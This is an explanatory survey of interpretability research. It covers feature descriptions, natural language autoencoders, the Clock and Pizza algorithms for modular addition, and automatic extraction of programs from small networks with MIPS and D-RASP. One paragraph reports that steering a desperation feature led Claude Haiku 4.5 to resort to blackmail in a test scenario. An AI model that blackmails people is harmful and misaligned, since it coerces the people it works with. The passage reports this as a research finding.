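The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results, directly tests whether feature descriptions predict effects. The test began with the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features active on this prompt both seemed to be about green. They responded to similar snippets, promoted similar words and were in similar layers. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

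The researchers found that the two features feed different later features. The effective one connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The ineffective one connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software. This suggested that the ineffective feature should matter when the prompt asks for a hex code. When they asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

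To see whether such connections help more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger Anthropic model, ranked the candidates from most to least likely, seeing them in several orders. With *n* candidates and the correct feature in position *r*, the score is

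$$\text{normalized rank} = \frac{r - 1}{n - 1}$$

so 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Snippets on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Snippets and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Snippets and the features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.355 would correspond to an average position of 2.4 for the correct feature, compared with 2.8 for snippets alone and 3 for guessing. Snippets, the usual material for writing labels, therefore helped little, and Opus was often wrong even with the fullest description. But the researchers had picked features that look alike, so ordinary labels probably do better on features in general. Ten groups are also too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences.

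Anthropic found the same pattern in features related to desperation. Strengthening one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it normally refuses. Strengthening the other candidates had no such effect. The effective feature fed into features about acting on desperation, whereas the others fed into features about discussing it.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

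A newer method skips features and describes an activation directly. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model (the verbalizer) turns an activation into text, and another (the reconstructor) turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs for three Claude models. They measured the share of variance explained,

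$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. It reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit, and the model later ended the poem with that word. The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The poem changed to match about half the time. But the verbalizer's texts also contained false statements about the prompt, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for recurring themes and checking any finding by another method.

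Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the reconstruction test. They imagine a text that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, deleting the part about bad news does not lower the score. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only as far as the new wording shifts the reconstruction. A good score therefore shows that the text identifies the state, but the test does not check the text's account of what the state does.

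Changing the words in the rabbit experiment changed the poem, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that "mouse" points the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the evidence about what this activation does came from steering the model. They make the same point about an experiment in which changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered the model's choice of number. The result shows that the state influences the choice, but the state could be a belief about rewards or just a representation of the instructions.

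*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the score misses in practice, using a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made a detectable difference, although the texts as a whole reconstructed well. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy. The claims they tested were also all about the input text, so the result doesn't show whether the score can detect a false statement about the model's processing.

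More training doesn't reliably help. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that, on three families of open models, unsupported details increased even as the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's alternative training method curbs this increase. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports a reduction in false claims, but shows that long training can worsen results on some auditing tasks.

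### The case for qualitative research

One response to these flawed scores is to rely less on scores. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young for researchers to know which numbers track the properties they care about. A single statistic can decide between two known hypotheses, but it helps little when nobody has thought of the right one. Their warning applies to numbers like Mahale's 99%. On Olah and Jermyn's own team, a new way of training features looked promising on summary statistics until someone inspected the features.

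One proposal is to trust the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise that can't have come from the instrument or any source other than the object being studied. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, it didn't matter how many dull samples he had looked at before. Lindsey and colleagues similarly defend their case studies as proofs that a mechanism exists in at least some contexts. The low success rate of their graphs doesn't undermine that modest claim. One swap that produces "Sacramento" is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an intermediate state on that prompt. A general statement such as "the model plans its rhymes" needs more evidence, and they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

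The same criterion counts against trusting a machine-written account just because it is detailed and coherent. Olah and Jermyn point out that some methods for explaining image classifiers produce striking pictures whose structure comes mostly from the original image. Similarly, much of the structure in a language model's paragraph may come from the model that wrote it rather than from the mechanism it describes. Olah and Jermyn also concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

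### Turning a sentence into a claim that can fail

A researcher can use a plain-language account as a source of hypotheses and still hold it to a test. The following steps combine the precautions that worked in the studies above:

1. Separate the words that identify a state from those that explain what it does. Šekrst and Geld recommend recording them in different fields.
2. Name the model, the components and the kind of prompt that the claim covers.
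3. Look for a rival explanation and a case that separates the two. Features active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might represent Texas or large southern cities. A prompt about Atlanta, or about a small town in Texas, would help to tell which.
4. Choose an intervention, and write down the expected output and the results that would count against the account.
5. Settle the labels, prompts and pass mark before running anything, and include a control such as an equal number of random features.

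Applied to the Dallas example, the steps change the account like this:

| Version | Account |
|---|---|
| Vague | The model thinks of Texas and uses this to find the capital. |
| Testable | In Claude 3.5 Haiku, on prompts of the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing [city] is", the "Texas" features determine which state's capital the model names. Replacing them with the corresponding features from a prompt about Seattle will change "Austin" to "Olympia". The same kind of swap will work for at least 16 of 20 new pairs of states, and swapping random features will not. |

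If the answer stays "Austin", the model probably has another route to it that these features don't control. If the answer is no longer a capital, the swap has disturbed more than the choice of state. Either result would count against the testable version, but both are consistent with the vague one.

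## Deriving equations and pseudocode from the weights

An equation gives the size of an effect as well as its direction, so a researcher can subtract its predictions from the network's real outputs to measure the error. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) derives the best-known equation for a whole trained network. The network was trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. On a clock face, *p* is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

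The network is a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. It reads *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers *c*. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized these first, and began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes over the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

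### From two numbers to a sum of cosines

The trained network places the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency *k*: counting from 0 up to *p* goes around the circle *k* times. One step is then an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. For each frequency, the network does the following:

1. It looks up $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode the input tokens.
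2. Its attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. With $\theta_a$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\theta_b$ for $w_k b$, the identities are $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$ and $\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$.
3. Its output weights compare the result with every candidate *c*, using $\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$. Since $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for each *c*, this takes only a weighted sum.

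Adding up the frequencies, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each, gives the logit:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Nanda and colleagues found these steps with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The embeddings contained only six frequencies of any size, and the rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five, with an error below 0.55%. Along the cosine direction for *k* = 14, the neurons' combined activity was mainly

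$$44.6\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - 43.6\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

which is the first identity in step 2 multiplied by about 44.

A smaller case shows what the frequencies contribute. With *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the right answer is 1.

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
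| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The first frequency alone ranks the right answer first, but only by 0.38. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another, so using all three widens the gap to 3.5. Using several frequencies matters much more with *p* = 113, where a single frequency gives the runner-up 0.998 and the right answer 1, so a tiny error anywhere in the network could reverse their order. With five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

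### Replacing parts of the network with the formula

Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the network with the corresponding parts of the formula, or deleted the parts that the formula leaves out. They measured the effect on the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A lower loss is better, and giving equal probability to all 113 answers would produce a loss of 4.73.

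| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted products of sines and cosines | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in *a* + *b* in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

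Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula is a correct way to add, so logits computed from it will give right answers whatever the network does inside. The tests on the neurons are more informative because the network's own output weights have to produce the right answers from the replacement. The fit to the logits is also more informative, since the formula explained 95% of their variance with just five fitted weights. Deleting the remaining 5% improved the loss, which suggests that this remainder was mostly noise.

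The formula describes the waves that enter the MLP layer and the waves that come out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that this leaves the layer unexplained, and that listing its output for every input does not explain how it works.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and found that some networks appear to use a different one. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. Model B was an ordinary transformer. In Model A, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally, which removed the network's easiest way to multiply. Both models learned the task and represented the numbers as points on circles.

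Model A averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

$$\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

It lies inside the circle, on a line whose angle is half that of *a* + *b*. All pairs with the same answer fall on the same line through the centre, and the area around that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. To get back to the full angle, the MLP layer can use absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The two procedures therefore produce different logits:

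$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the extra factor is 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 at the three frequencies. It lowers the right answer's total from 3 to 1.75 and raises the totals of the highest-scoring wrong answers, 3 and 6, from −0.50 to 0.22.

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. Gradient symmetricity uses cosine similarity to compare how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. The responses match for an average, which treats both inputs alike, but generally differ for a product, where the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, divided by their spread over all pairs. It is low if the logits depend strongly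 on *a* − *b*, as the Pizza's extra factor implies.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also isolated each of Model A's three main circles and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which might have seemed a decent fit without the Pizza formula for comparison.

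The drop to 91.4% comes from a weakness of the Pizza. When two numbers sit on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Model A has three further circles on which such pairs lie close together, and using all six circles, it answers every pair correctly. Yip and colleagues found a similar correction at twice each main frequency. This correction makes the logits of Pizza networks look more like the Clock's, so logits alone can be misleading about which procedure a network uses.

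Yip and colleagues also explained what the neurons in a Pizza network do. Each neuron computes a ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, of a wave with its own shift φ. Its output weights have twice that shift. Adding up many neurons with evenly spread shifts approximates an integral, much as adding thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

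This fills the gap for networks with fixed attention, and the pattern held in another 150 transformers.

Neither formula covers every network that learns the task. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the other networks used lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study.

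### Whether the two procedures are really one

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including both designs used by Zhong and colleagues. In the first layer, most neurons receive a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. If both waves have the same shift, the neuron's input depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. They found this pattern even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of its neurons, and the inputs filled a disc in those dimensions, whereas a Clock would produce a circle.

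When they recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two measures, neither always separated networks with trained attention from those with fixed attention. But gradient symmetricity still differed substantially between the two designs, and a few neurons in the trained-attention networks carried a wave in *a* + *b*, as multiplication would produce. The results fit a mixture better than either algorithm alone, with the networks mostly averaging and trained attention adding some multiplication. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that hybrids exist.

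McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a more abstract description that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, a neuron with a single frequency responds to a spaced-out set of possible answers, and several frequencies together leave only one. The description fits both algorithms equally well because it omits how the network combines *a* and *b*, the one step where they differ. Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. However, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose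 a way to compare networks without writing a description.

A more detailed formula can also reveal errors that a summary hides. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks and derived what the logits become when every frequency is present and the shifts are evenly spread. With squaring in place of ReLU, the logit for *c* is proportional to

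$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2a] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2b]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo *p* and 0 otherwise. The network therefore also gives some support to 2*a* and 2*b*. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, these are 6 and 3, the same wrong answers that came second under the Pizza formula. The right answer still wins, but someone who described the network simply as adding the two numbers would not predict which errors come closest.

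Researchers have since looked for the same mathematics elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric identities in an image-generating network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer can turn modular multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had found no simple pattern because they looked for waves as a function of the numbers rather than of their exponents.

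*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that large language models use the Clock for ordinary addition. Its evidence includes activations that closely follow a helix (a set of circles plus a straight line) for *a* + *b*, which supports the claim that the models store the answer in that form. But the Pizza also ends with a circular representation of *a* + *b*, so the helix alone can't show how the models computed the answer.

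### What pseudocode leaves open

Both procedures fit the same pseudocode:

```
for each frequency k:
    turn a and b into angles
    combine them into the angle of a + b
    score every c by how close its angle is
return the c with the highest total score
```

A person can follow these lines, and they fix the order of the steps. A computer can't run them until someone supplies the following:

- The frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' list holds for one network. He and colleagues show that the random starting weights decide which frequency each neuron ends up with, so another training run may need a different list.
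- The weight of each frequency in the total, which Nanda and colleagues had to fit to the network's logits.
- The meaning of "combine". The programmer must choose multiplication, averaging or some mixture.
- The nonlinear function. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then replaced it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$ but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with $x$ or $x^3$.
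- The number of neurons and their shifts. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives explicit weights with random shifts and proves that the chance of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. A program needs a finite number. It also can't assume that every neuron will settle on one frequency, since Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that training a single neuron need not have this result.
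- A rule for ties. On a clock face, the Pizza formula gives 2 and 8 the same score for 1 + 7 at every frequency. Odd frequencies contribute nothing, and even ones can't distinguish 2 from 8.
- The permitted inputs. The formula works for *a* = 200, but Nanda and colleagues' network has no embedding for 200. In the multiplication network's case, 0 is not a power of 3, so the method of adding exponents needs a separate rule for it.
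- The tolerance. "Approximately equal" could mean that the program picks the same answer as the network, or that its logits are within some stated distance of the network's.

Filling in these details makes the account easier to prove wrong, because the program then gives a definite output for every permitted input. Its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network, is easy to measure here because there are only 12,769 input pairs. But the one-line program `return (a + b) % 113` would also score close to 100%. The same problem arises when software extracts a program without a human analyst. The longer program is only worth having if it predicts something the short one can't, such as the sizes of the logits or how they change when a researcher removes frequency 14.

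## Extracting a program automatically from a small network

Nanda and colleagues had to recognize the trigonometry in their network's weights before they could write it down. For some small networks, software can now do much of this work and return a runnable program.

### From state machines to Transformer Programs

Researchers first extracted programs from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each item. If the hidden states fall into a limited number of groups, a finite automaton can replace the network. The automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) cites work of this kind from 2005 onwards.

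A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so it needs a different kind of program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. For example, a RASP program can count how often each letter occurs in a string by selecting all the positions that hold the same letter and counting them. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP code into transformer weights. Researchers can use the resulting networks to test interpretability tools, because they already know which program each network implements. But the compiler can't turn a trained transformer into RASP code.

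Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the network before training. In their Transformer Programs, the residual stream consists of separate named variables. Most attention heads match one variable against another and copy a value from a single position, while each MLP layer is a lookup table. Each choice in the program starts as a mixture of the possible options, and training gradually settles on one. Software then converts the trained network directly into Python. The programs scored above 99% on five of seven test tasks. They did worse on longer inputs, and in the hardest setting they scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts programs from a specially designed transformer.

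Runnable code can still be hard to understand. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied two programs of over 2,000 lines each that rank the items in a list by frequency. The researchers could trace particular errors but could not recover the full algorithm.

Lee and colleagues also found that tests on random samples can miss errors. One program, which reports how often each item occurs, scored 100% on its test set but returned 6 for a list of seven 4s. It counted all seven, but no training example had the answer 7, so the program had no such label to output. For a second network of the same design, they tested all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors.

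### MIPS: from recurrent networks to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, which converts recurrent networks into Python in four steps:

1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task with 100% test accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights. Many sets of weights produce the same outputs, so MIPS transforms them into a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of an integer.
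3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or integers. This turns the network into a finite state machine, which lookup tables can describe completely.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables, and insert them into a Python loop.

When the network adds two binary numbers, its hidden states form four clusters. They correspond to two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The central lines of the extracted program are

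```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

where `c` and `d` are the next two digits, `b` is the carry, `a` is the answer digit and `^` means XOR. This is ordinary column addition. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program verification tool, to prove that the code correctly adds any two binary numbers, including those outside the test set.

The second step can determine whether the code is readable. For a network that sums the last five numbers, MIPS without simplification produced formulas with constants such as 198 and 483. With simplification, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

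MIPS solved 32 of 62 benchmark tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that had to infer each rule from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks failed to learn, so on the 30 tasks MIPS didn't solve, it failed to extract a program from a network that had learned the task. Several of these tasks have very simple rules, such as returning the largest number so far. Extraction can fail because of the limits of the target language. MIPS failed on majority votes, for example, because the networks stored information as continuous values, which don't fit into a finite table.

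### The operations of D-RASP

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from transformers with standard design and training. The target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), uses the same softmax attention as a real transformer.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At each position, `token` records which token is there and `pos` records the position number. Both are lists that contain a single 1 and otherwise only zeros. The program then builds new variables with these operations:

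- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions. If $q(i)$ is the query variable at position *i* and $k(s)$ is the key variable at position *s*, the score is $\alpha(i,s) = q(i)^\top A\, k(s)$. When both variables are `token`, the matrix *A* is a table with one row and one column per token, and the score is a single entry in it.
- `aggregate` converts the scores into attention weights and takes a weighted average of a variable *u* over the current and earlier positions:

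$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} \frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{s' \le i} e^{\alpha(i,s')}}\, u(s)$$

- `element_wise_op` applies a function to the variables at one position, as an MLP layer does.
- `project` uses a table to convert a variable into logits, which the program adds up to get its prediction.

The program for finding the most frequent letter in a string needs only three lines. Leaving out the handling of special markers, they are

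```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "b a c a a", with a BOS marker at the beginning and a SEP separator at the end. Line 1 has no selectors, so it weights all seven positions equally. At SEP, `a1` therefore contains 3/7 for "a" and 1/7 for each of "b" and "c". Line 2 gives each letter a logit proportional to its share, so "a" gets the highest logit. These shares are continuous values of the kind that MIPS could not handle on majority votes.

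### An exact translation that grows with depth

The main obstacle to translating a transformer into D-RASP is layer normalization. Before a component reads the residual stream *x*, this step subtracts the mean of the stream and divides by its standard deviation σ:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

The left side is the usual formula, where γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since σ depends on everything in the stream, the effect of one variable depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a learned constant, as on the right. This makes the step linear, so each part of the stream has a separate effect.

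In the first layer, the stream at position *i* is $E\,t_i + P\,p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos` and the matrices *E* and *P* turn them into activations. With *Q* and *K* for a head's query and key weights, its attention score is

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_s + P p_s)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token and position with position. Each becomes one `select` line. The table for the token-with-token term is $E^\top Q^\top K E$, which has one entry for every pair of tokens. Its size doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream, and a person can look up what each entry means.

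Huang and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure through all the layers gives a program with exactly the same outputs as the network, provided that the linear step can replace layer normalization exactly. The cost is length. Information that reaches a component directly may have a different effect from the same information passing through a head first, so every route needs its own variable. Every head also needs a `select` line for each pair of variables. The formula that Huang and colleagues give for the number of lines produces these figures for a network with four heads per layer:

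| Layer | Variables before | `select` lines | Other lines | Variables after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 180 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

Each layer multiplies the number of variables by 10 and the number of `select` lines by 100. The four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines in total and ends with 20,000 `project` lines, a constant term and the final prediction. The program for a one-layer network with the same number of heads has only 56 lines.

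### Pruning and replacement by primitives

Huang and colleagues never write out the full program. They start with an ordinary circuit graph, which has far fewer connections, and expand only what survives each round of pruning:

1. Give each connection between components an adjustable gate, and replace the signal with a learned constant when the gate is closed. Training penalizes both open gates and differences between the pruned and original networks' output probabilities. It also finds the constants for layer normalization.
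2. Divide the surviving connections into separate routes and prune again. Where possible, replace each MLP layer with a sum of functions that each take one input.
3. Expand the surviving attention heads into `select` lines and prune those.

The software then tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives, simple operations from a library the researchers wrote. The primitive `k==q` gives a high score when two values are equal, and `k==q-1` selects the preceding position. Another, called "harden", puts a 1 at the largest entry in a list and zeros everywhere else. The software accepts a simpler table only if match accuracy stays at or above 95% of its level after pruning. If no primitive fits, it pushes the table's entries towards zero and whole numbers to make them easier to read.

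Repeating the process with different penalties gives programs of different lengths. Huang and colleagues choose the shortest one with a match accuracy of at least 90%. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network give the same output at every position scored during training. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, both the 56-line and the 16,201,616-line translations shrank to three lines.

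### A program that copies a string

One of the extracted programs copies a string of numbers in which no number occurs twice. It comes from a network with two layers and one head in each. In simplified notation, it reads

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==BOS))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
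6. logits2 = project(op=(out==EOS))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Given "BOS 7 3 9 SEP", it should produce "7 3 9 EOS", where EOS marks the end.

Line 1 makes each position attend to the one before it, and line 2 stores the previous position's token in `a1`. At the 3, for example, `a1` holds 7. Line 3 selects a position whose `a1` equals the current token, which is the one right after an earlier copy of that token. SEP has no earlier copy, so a special rule selects the position whose `a1` is BOS, where the first number is. Line 4 puts the token from the selected position into `a2`, and line 5 raises that token's logit. Line 6 adds a constant preference for EOS, which determines the output only when no number's logit has been raised. Line 7 combines the two sets of logits.

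| Current token | Matching position | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | The 7, which follows BOS | 7 |
| 7 | The 3, which follows the first 7 | 3 |
| 3 | The 9, which follows the first 3 | 9 |
| 9 | SEP, which follows the first 9 | EOS |

Lines 1 to 4 describe a previous-token head followed by an induction head, the same pair that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The program's match accuracy is 94%.

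The code also predicts the network's behavior on inputs outside the training task. In "7 3 7 9", two positions follow a 7, so line 3 matches both and line 4 averages them, giving 3 and 9 equal support. Running the network on strings like this would test whether the program describes the network correctly beyond the inputs used to extract it.

### Which networks the method can decompile

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. Their main criterion for length generalization was at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They extracted programs using inputs of all lengths up to 150, so a program had to match the network's behaviour on the longer inputs too.

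Eleven tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting, counting and copying. The other 17 involved formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. In these tasks, the network had to list every token that could come next at each step. For each task, the researchers kept the network that generalized best.

| Type of task | Length generalization | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
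| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

Earlier researchers conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that short RASP programs can solve. These results support the conjecture by showing that many of the networks that generalize compute their answers in a way that a short program can reproduce. Bakalova (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, limits the conclusion to "small models and simple tasks".

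The pattern holds less consistently across repeated training runs. For each generalizing algorithmic task, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, they decompiled two networks although none of the ten generalized. On reversing a string, they decompiled nine although only eight generalized. On copying strings in which single numbers could repeat but pairs could not, all ten networks generalized but three could not be decompiled.

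### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues regard the failures on non-generalizing networks as a finding about transformers, since such networks may have no short program to extract. They also acknowledge that the method can miss a short program if layer normalization is essential or an MLP layer can't be split up.

For five formal languages, extraction failed even though the network generalized, with 100% accuracy at every length tested. Layer normalization was the obstacle in all five cases, because replacing its divisor with a constant changed the network's outputs too much.

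The clearest case involves nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from networks trained with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but not 3. The program for depth 4 has just four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

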